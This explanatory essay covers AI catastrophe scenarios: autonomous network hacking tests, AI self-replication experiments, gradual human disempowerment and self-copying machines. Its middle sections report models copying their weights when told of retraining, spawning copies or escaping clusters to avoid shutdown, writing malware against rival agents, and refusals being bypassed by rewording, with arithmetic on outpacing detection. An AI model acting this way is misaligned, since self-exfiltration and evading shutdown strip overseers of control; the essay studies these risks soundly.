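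The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the test network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the scores as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

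The price of an attempt may be as important as its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost less than $1.7 million, so an AI would not need a government's budget to try to break into many organisations at once.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could stay hidden from people looking for it, which RAND's third condition requires. They are better evidence about part of the second condition, but an intruder in a chemical company's computers would still need raw materials, working machinery and staff willing to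 make something new without asking why.

### What machines still need from people

Even an AI that had broken into every computer on Earth would still run on machines that people power, cool and repair. This dependence is an unusual limit because it doesn't require anyone to detect or outwit the AI.

The chips alone depend on a long chain of specialised firms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) identifies several stages where a replacement would be very hard to find. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, is central to manufacturing and packaging the most advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory those chips need. Each of these firms has its own suppliers, and an AI would have to replace them all to make new chips.

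Data centres also need electricity. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a new AI data centre can be running in a year, but the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade. Grids need constant balancing. When one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that covers 13 American states, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago.

Suppose everyone stopped work at once. Nobody has tried this, so the times below are rough estimates based on how such equipment normally works.

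| When | What would probably stop | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days after people leave | Most of the public grid | Power stations run short of fuel or shut themselves down, and nobody repairs faults |
| Minutes after the blackout | Data centres whose backup fails | Batteries last only long enough for diesel generators to start |
| One to several days after the blackout | Most other data centres | The diesel runs out, and chips overheat within minutes without cooling |
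| Weeks to months | Parts of sites with their own solar or water power | Filters clog, pumps leak, and fans and power supplies fail |
| Years | The last working chips | Spare parts run out and no factory is making more |

If the data centres' own staff walked out but everyone else kept working, the power would stay on and the computers would fail gradually as their parts wore out. That might happen sooner than their owners planned. Fortune (2026) reports that rapid swings in the power that AI data centres draw are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far earlier than expected. The Roko Report, a newsletter, describes a scenario in which the last cooling pumps break down by day 100 and the last AI systems fail within a year. Those dates are guesswork. A small site with solar panels and a warehouse full of spare parts might last much longer, particularly if it had robots to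 fit the parts.

Robots already do some industrial work. They carry silicon wafers around chip factories, drive ore trucks in some Australian mines and fetch tapes in data storage libraries. But people designed these workplaces around the machines and do the repairs when something breaks. Finding a leak behind a wall of pipes or repairing a power line after a storm is a different job each time. Bengio and colleagues still listed reasoning about physical space among the things AI systems did badly in early 2026. If every person left the electricity, mining or chip industry today, its output would soon fall to nothing.

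Much of the necessary skill isn't written down, either. An essay from AI Impacts, the research project where Grace works, points out that engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and that rival organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these engineers would destroy the system that kept it running. A very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be confident of this without testing the whole supply chain, and until then killing everyone would risk its own survival. The tests would also be hard to hide, since they would involve running mines, factories and power stations without staff.

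Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that have passed this point. They would have the factories, mines and robots to keep increasing their numbers without human labour, even if a plague killed everyone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when such AI might arrive. Cotra thinks it will probably arrive within 10 years. Lee thinks it could take 50 years or longer, because robots and self-driving cars have developed more slowly than people expected. AI's recent successes in mathematics and hacking suggest that it could soon help engineers design better robots, but they don't settle the disagreement, because neither field involves physical work such as lifting, wiring or repairs.

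Cotra's definition requires growth, but an AI might aim only to survive. It could run on existing chips and take parts from broken machines. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that AI would depend less on large data centres if capable systems needed fewer resources. A finished model can already run on far fewer chips than it took to train. A lone AI with a few robots and no human opponents might therefore keep running for years. It would eventually need an industry to replace its chips, unless it could build factories that copied themselves.

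All this makes a sudden extinction unlikely while AI depends on human labour, at least if the AI cares about anything that requires it to survive. It protects people much less against disempowerment, because an AI in charge of companies and governments could keep them working by paying or threatening them, as human rulers have always done. Butler expected his machines to treat people kindly because they would need human labour. In principle, workers could bring down such a ruler by refusing to work, but they would have to recognise it and act together, while their own hospitals and water supplies relied on the same grid. Recognising it would be hard, since an electrician at a substation cannot tell which of the computers it supplies are working against people.

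### Handing over power without a revolt

Every job that machines learn to do makes AI less dependent on people, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to hand those jobs over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose power this way even if no AI plotted to take it. In the paper's account, people lose control of the economy, culture and government one decision at a time, because machines become the cheaper or better choice for almost everything.

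Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people fairly well at present partly because of voting, strikes and consumer choice, but more because the institutions cannot work without people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and the customer has money to spend because an employer needs the customer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour. If AI did the work, that money would no longer flow to workers by default, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

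Several pressures would push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals. Employing people brings taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Young people may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, leaving employers fewer people to hire.

People might not get much warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on economists' simulations, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete. People who can do essential tasks that machines can't are in demand until machines learn those tasks too, and then they have to compete with machines on price. People in a country could therefore see pay rise for years and take it as proof that the worry was mistaken.

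Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, living on investments or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction even if nobody planned it. Relative disempowerment might be quite pleasant to live through, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

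Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to educate people and keep some of their support. A state that raised its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and defence would need its citizens much less. Culture has also depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

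Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice this happening and still fail to stop it, because each part of society would weaken the others' defences. For example, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could use their money to influence both the state and the voters. The researchers add that making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would face the same competition.

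Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account too mechanical, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers hear a rumour about their bank and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If many people came to believe that they were losing their place in society, Jedlička would expect political movements, counter-movements and serious conflict well before the process was complete. Countries might also take different paths, and trends might reverse. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology makes change possible but people decide whether to pursue it.

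Some resistance is already visible in the local campaigns that have led developers to cancel data centres. Jedlička is less fair in saying that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, since they do consider opposition and explain why it might fail. Conflict also would not guarantee that people kept control, because a government that feared unrest or a rival country might turn to AI faster. Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it does not show who would win the conflict.

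Another difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues explain more clearly why people would hand over decisions than why they could never take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation is not the same as losing power permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace a system and institutions that can change the rules. A company that lets software choose its suppliers can usually go back to choosing them itself. This becomes harder once the staff who knew how have left and rivals would overtake the company during the change, but governments have forced whole industries to accept costly changes before by binding every competitor at once.

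It is also unclear who would lose power. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners might become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. That would be a grave concentration of power, but some humans would still be in charge. Humanity as a whole would be disempowered only if competition forced even the owners to give up control, or if their systems stopped obeying them.

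The record so far doesn't show that this is under way. Labour's share of income stayed remarkably steady through earlier waves of automation, including electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those technologies replaced particular tasks and people moved on to others, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work. If they are right, the past century's steady figures are a poor guide to the future, and the time to resist is limited, because strikes and tax revolts put pressure on companies and governments only while those institutions still need the people taking part.

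## AI software that copies itself

People can take power back from an AI system only if they can stop it. Stopping it is fairly easy while it runs in one company's data centre, because the company can turn off the computers. If it runs on thousands of machines with different owners in different countries, somebody has to find and disable every copy, because any copy they miss could start spreading again.

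Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to other computers and running there without human help. It must copy its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are the largest part of the system. It also needs software to run the model and a harness, the program that lets the model carry out commands as well as produce text.

An AI's ability to copy itself is separate from its tendency to try, and it would need both to escape on its own. If a criminal released a self-copying AI on purpose, only the ability would matter, because the criminal would supply the motive.

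### Tests of the ability

In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave AI models direct access to another computer to test whether they could set up working copies of themselves there. Qwen2.5-32B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded 70% of the time, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Once a model has permission to use the second computer, copying itself mostly involves routine computer administration.

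RepliBench, a benchmark from the AI Security Institute (AISI), separately tests obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting copies running on it, and keeping them running. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks results on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

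Those models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at starting copies and keeping them running. Because RepliBench tests these parts separately, its scores are a poor guide to whether a model could complete a whole attempt. For example, a system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not mean a model could replicate in the real world.

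Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the stages together in May 2026. In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues told an AI agent to break into a particular computer and install a working model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The open models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their makers keep the weights private, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

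| Model | What it installed | Runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 33% |
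| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

Newer models did much better than older ones, and the smallest model in the table did better than one more than four times its size. The table leaves out refusals, which were common. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting refusals, it succeeded in about 15% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in about 7%. Refusals are weak protection, because Air and colleagues could get around them by describing the task differently, and anyone with an open model's weights can train them away.

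Researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In the laboratory, they saved each successful copy and used it to attack the next target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, three successes in a row would happen about once in 1,000 tries, although a copy outside the laboratory could try again after a failure.

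A second version used four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian computer and then left it alone. It broke into the American computer and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the Finnish computer, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it, though the last copy could have continued.

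The test conditions made this easier than it would normally be. Each target had one simple weakness, no security software and no defenders. The researchers instructed the model to replicate and arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name. Every target also had a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, and few computers on the open internet have a suitable one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects less frightening results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

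Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", but their review covers models only up to mid-2025. Besides Palisade's work, two other studies from 2026 are relevant. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that used an AI model to plan its attacks. People can stop an ordinary worm by repairing the weakness it uses, but this one worked out a different approach for each machine, so a single repair would not have been enough.

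According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an AI worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines on a network of 33 over seven days, and one run reached seven generations of copies. Captured machines with GPUs could run the AI model for copies on weaker machines, which makes the shortage of GPUs less of an obstacle. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers had not designed the worm to hide.

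In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested much cheaper hardware. They split a version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, where it ran, though slowly. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 altogether. In a separate experiment, they released an AI worm on a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

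Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project. He argues that the researchers' own software launched the agents and instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. Kurtzer is right that nobody had yet shown a small model spreading by itself across household devices, so that part of Anthropic's claim is a forecast.

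### Whether AI systems try to copy themselves

AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate, even though their scores had risen so much. Models have made attempts when researchers set up a particular trigger. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In another 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then moved its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

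In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 21 model variants in a less unusual situation. All the variants dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Each acted as an agent that provided an online service from a cluster, a group of computers that share work. The researchers told the agent to keep the service available and warned that existing services might lose some of their running copies. An automatic process then kept shutting copies down. The agent could replace them in the same cluster, where the process would shut down the new ones too, or escape by setting up a separate cluster.

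Eighteen of the 21 agents started extra copies of themselves in at least some runs, although nobody had told them to. Only seven set up a separate group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it in 40%. Mistral Small started extra copies in every run but never escaped. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in only 20% of runs, but exceeded three copies in 80%. In related tests at the same laboratory, some models tried to replicate when threatened with shutdown, even though their instructions forbade it.

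The agents may have been doing their job, although Liu and colleagues describe them as responding to an "existential" threat. An engineer with orders to keep a website running would also start new servers as the old ones disappeared. The agents had access to the cluster and could start a copy with one command, without breaking into anything. The results are therefore poor evidence of a wish to survive, but better evidence for Omohundro's point that a system may protect itself because that helps with some other task.

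Competition can also lead AI agents to create software that copies itself. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which each agent had to translate the same system into a different programming language without knowing about the others. When the agents noticed conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals. Only the malware copied itself, not the AI models that wrote it.

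In an essay about METR's research, Robert Wiblin gives a related reason why a model might start an unauthorised operation inside an AI company. Training rewards models for being very aggressive about solving a problem, or at least about convincing people that they have solved it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their instructions largely to improve a test score. If extra copies would have raised that score, the same motive could have led them to copy themselves.

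### When the number of copies would grow

If each copy makes *k* attempts to copy itself before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it leaves *ks* successors on average. The population can keep growing only if *ks* is greater than 1, just as an infectious disease can keep spreading only if each case causes more than one new case on average.

With *k* = 10 and Claude Opus 4's success rate of 6%, *ks* is 0.6, so 100 copies would make 60 in the next generation, then 36, and about 8 in the fifth generation. The population would still make 150 new copies in total before it died out, which might be enough to do serious damage. With Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, *ks* is 3.3, and 100 copies would lead to about 39,000 in the fifth generation.

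Defenders can lower either number. The figures below are illustrations, except that the success rates of 33% and 6% come from Palisade's tests.

| Situation | *k* | *s* | *ks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Defenders remove each copy after three attempts | 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Only one target in ten has suitable hardware | 10 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| Faster removal and better security halve both numbers | 5 | 0.165 | 0.83 |
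| Nobody notices a copy for ten days, and few attempts succeed | 240 | 0.06 | 14.4 |

The last row assumes one attempt an hour. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Ten days allows 240 attempts, so the number of copies would grow even if only slightly more than 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

A self-copying AI may be easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers of that size to stand out on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies move large files all the time. Their agents also used several transfer methods and sometimes downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. A bank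 with no AI models of its own would probably find a copy sooner than a laboratory that runs hundreds.

Detection mainly reduces *k*, while other defences reduce *s*. Owners can repair weaknesses, cancel stolen passwords and divide a network so that one captured machine cannot reach the rest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists all of these as still effective against an adaptive worm. As copies take over the easy machines, later attempts meet better-protected ones, so *s* falls and growth slows. But *s* might rise for a while if copies learn from earlier ones. When small models in the Anthropic tests left notes for their successors, success at one setup task increased from 45% to as much as 84%.

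Palisade published a simulator that leaves out most of these limits. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies of Claude Opus in 12 hours, given an unlimited supply of targets. One copy would grow to about that number if every copy made an attempt every 45 minutes, 81% of attempts succeeded and nobody removed any copies. But the Opus agents in the experiment installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, and Qwen's own success rate was 19%. With that success rate, one copy would become about 16 in 12 hours.

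Cheap devices far outnumber GPU servers, and many have poor security, but they are slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, 100 devices would become 100,000 in about a month. That would give defenders time to respond, but people rarely check devices such as television boxes for intruders, and no company could turn off all the infected devices.

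### The rogue replication scenario

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treated AI agents that obtain their own resources and avoid shutdown as a distinct danger. No leading model could yet carry out every step. AI companies had already included replication in their safety policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI later gave it less weight, even as measured ability was rising. Anthropic's first policy made replication a reason for stricter safeguards, but the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a model's release.

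An agent that rents its computers must earn at least what they cost, and whether one could do so remains largely untested. Air and colleagues put the hardware for Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would need roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B would need about $44,000 to $70,000. AISI found that models were fairly good at simplified tasks involving money, but neither Palisade nor Anthropic required a copy to cover its own costs. Honest work might not pay enough, because customers could download the same model and run it themselves. Fraud might pay better, but it would give banks and the police a reason to look for the agent.

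An AI agent could steal computing power instead of earning money to pay for it, and this scenario looks more plausible than it did in 2024. A model that can break into another machine and copy itself now runs on a single GPU, and with further progress one TV box, or two dozen of them, might be enough. But this applies only to small models. Nolan notes that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, or adjustable values, and need a data centre. A model of that size would take up nearly five terabytes if it used the same storage per parameter as Qwen3.5-122B. The models that could spread most easily are therefore some way behind, in capability, those that would be most dangerous if they spread.

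According to Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that people may soon be unable to stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers in many countries. An expert told Live Science that a system as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself now, because it would need too many resources. Both may be right, but about different systems. Small models keep improving, so in a few years a model that can run on a stolen GPU may be as capable as today's best models, but defenders will also have better AI by then.

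Avoiding shutdown has the least evidence behind it. Models did especially badly at keeping access to a computer in RepliBench, and nobody was trying to shut down Palisade's copies. A later scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, a rogue replication version of *AI 2027*, had the first rogue AIs appearing in mid-2026, after the release of capable open models, and growing to about 100,000 by November. About 70% of them would be trying to make money and 3% would have destructive aims. The open models arrived roughly on time, and Palisade's chain shows that some of them could replicate under easy conditions. But in mid-October, when the scenario had rogue AIs already spreading widely, Zhou and Freeman still estimated that self-replication by small models on household devices was months away.

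## Physical machines that build copies of themselves

A self-copying AI program can't build the computers it spreads to, so its numbers are limited by what human factories produce. A self-replicating machine would not have that limit, because it would build physical copies of itself from the materials around it. Engineers have imagined such machines as small as a bacterium and as large as an industrial estate.

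### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce, which many people thought impossible. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, records a common argument that a machine must contain a description of itself to copy itself. Because that description is part of the machine, the argument goes, the machine must also contain a description of the description, and so on for ever.

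Von Neumann escaped this regress by using the description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

1. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives.
2. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the other two in the right order.
4. A tape holds a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not of the tape itself.

The controller passes the tape to the constructor, which follows the description on it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then passes the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape. Finally, the controller puts the second tape into the new machine and switches it on. The machine has to both follow the description and copy it, because offspring without a tape could not reproduce, and copying alone would produce only more tapes.

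Living cells work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it for each daughter cell. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann knew that simpler schemes could produce copies, but he wanted machines that could evolve. In his scheme, a change to the tape appears in the offspring and passes to its descendants.

Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a sea of spare parts, picking out the ones it needed to build a copy of itself. He later developed a rigorous version on a mathematical grid, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. It was published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). His work showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but the robot is supplied with ready-made parts, and how hard it is to reproduce depends heavily on what those parts are. A robot that only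 has to put a fuse into another finished robot could "reproduce" very easily. *From Idea to Reality* records that von Neumann thought choosing parts neither too large nor too small was a matter of common sense.

### Grey goo

A small enough machine could take its parts from living things. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building products molecule by molecule, using tiny machines that could also copy themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People called this the "grey goo" problem, although the replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained that the name stressed that replicators able to wipe out all life might still be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

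Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much wider audience in April 2000 with an essay in Wired magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines (machines on the scale of molecules) differ from earlier weapons because they can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on the subject, replies that a ban would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences.

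### How fast replicators could consume living matter

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how fast grey goo could spread. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) The smallest replicator he thought plausible has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in living things would be enough to make about 1.2 trillion tonnes of replicators. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of a single replicator would reach that mass in a little over two hours.

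Limited energy, scarce elements and distance would all slow replicators down. Ordinary rock contains too little energy to run them, so they would have to feed on living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel. The designs Freitas looked at contain much more sulphur than living things or soil do, and gathering enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Replicators drifting on the wind would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only about 40 minutes if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites.

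A clever designer could get round much of this, but waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules of heat. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only when it is hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, when the replicators consume the remaining half of all living matter, is therefore:

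t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released, kT⁴ is the rate at which the Earth radiates heat at temperature T, and S is the rate at which it absorbs sunlight.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | About 19 months |
| 19°C | About 4 months |
| 92°C, when water boils | About 12 days |

The faster replicators spread, the more heat they would give off and the easier they would be to notice. Freitas estimates that they would take about 20 months to consume all living matter if they warmed the planet by 4°C, roughly the amount he thought climate scientists would notice at once. If they warmed it by 19°C, heat would begin to limit their growth when they weighed only 0.001% as much as all living matter, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. Much slower replicators might avoid noticeable warming, but they would have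 to consume living matter faster than plants grew back, a rate Freitas puts at between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter a year.

The result depends heavily on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler thought a thousandth of that energy might be enough in theory, which would allow the last doubling to take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas knew of no design that would use so little. McCluskey (2000) objected on a mailing list that Freitas assumes all the heat would be released where it would limit the replicators.

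Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could catch every scenario he studied early enough for an effective defence. That is hard to accept given one of his own examples, in which airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide could go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. He hoped that sensitive dust monitors would find them sooner, and proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots from each of a million sites to clear the air with tiny nets. Hal Finney replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky (2000) quoted with approval, that such a defence would need some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world many times over before anybody built it. Early detection is useful only if people already have something that can stop the replicators, and Joy thought any shield of this kind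 would itself be too dangerous to use.

Freitas argued more convincingly that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by chance. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful work would not require such a machine. A desktop factory of tiny machines could be bolted in place and use purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. It might make the parts for a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but it could not move around, feed on living things or evolve. Drexler said that physics allows runaway replicators but that nobody could build one with the tools of the time.

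He and Phoenix wanted governments to forbid them anyway, but they worried more about an arms race in weapons made by these factories. If they are right, there is no commercial reason to build grey goo, but somebody who wanted to destroy life would still have one.

### The lunar factory and the problem of closure

A robot on a factory floor is not surrounded by the spare parts it would need to copy itself. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating machine can supply. Engineers at NASA's 1980 summer study in California examined closure closely because they wanted a factory that could grow on the Moon, where every imported part would have to come by rocket.

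Their "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes. After landing, its robots would spend a year melting lunar soil into paving and assembling a round factory 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Other robots would dig up soil, chemical plants would separate its elements, and workshops would turn these into parts for new machines. The study's engineering section, *Feasibility*, assumes that the factory could make another 100 tonnes of itself each year. The engineers described their figures as crude estimates.

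A self-copying factory needs closure in matter, energy and information, meaning that it has to make every part, power itself and control the work. Adding a machine to make a missing part, such as a ball bearing, can create new gaps because that machine has parts of its own. The list of parts eventually ends if making each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to it, but never ends if the average is more than one.

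Supplying the last of a factory's materials from lunar soil would take a lot of processing because some of the elements it needs are rare. The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram it built, for three mixtures of materials.

| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's simplified lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
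| Typical American use of minerals, excluding fuel | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| All materials used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for about 90% closure. The team therefore suggested that importing the last 5% to 10% might be cheaper. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". They are light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) also planned to begin with partial closure. They estimated that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years and at first controlled remotely by people, could grow into a completely self-sufficient industry.

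Today's machines are far from being able to build complete copies of themselves. A RepRap, a 3D printer for hobbyists, can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors, metal rods and chips and put the machine together. A whole industrial economy comes closest, since it makes nearly all the machines it uses to build other machines. But it relies on millions of human workers, and even the United States imports its most advanced chips.

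Needing to import even a small share of its parts can limit how fast a self-copying factory grows. Suppose a robot factory makes 95% of its own mass and imports the other 5% as chips and instruments. If outside suppliers can send 1,000 tonnes of these a year, the factory can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year. Starting from 100 tonnes and doubling every year, it would reach that limit in the ninth year. It would then need about 50,000 more years to reach a billion tonnes. If the suppliers' output doubled every four years instead, the factory would also double every four years in the long run, however fast its own robots worked. It could avoid this limit by making simpler chips itself or using fewer chips, but it would have to do so before the shortage stopped its growth.

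### Twenty-three doublings

A billion tonnes is about half the steel the world makes each year. It is ten million times the mass of the lunar seed, so the seed would have to double slightly more than 23 times to reach it (2²³ is about 8.4 million).

| Time for each doubling | Time from 100 tonnes to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| 2 years | About 46 years |
| 1 year | About 23 years |
| 6 months | About 12 years |
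| 1 month | Just under 2 years |
| 1 week | Just over 5 months |

The size of the seed makes surprisingly little difference, since a seed a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings. The NASA team noticed that growth would be faster if all the existing factories worked together on each new one, because each would then start work sooner. In their ideal case, the same growth would take about 16 years instead of 23.

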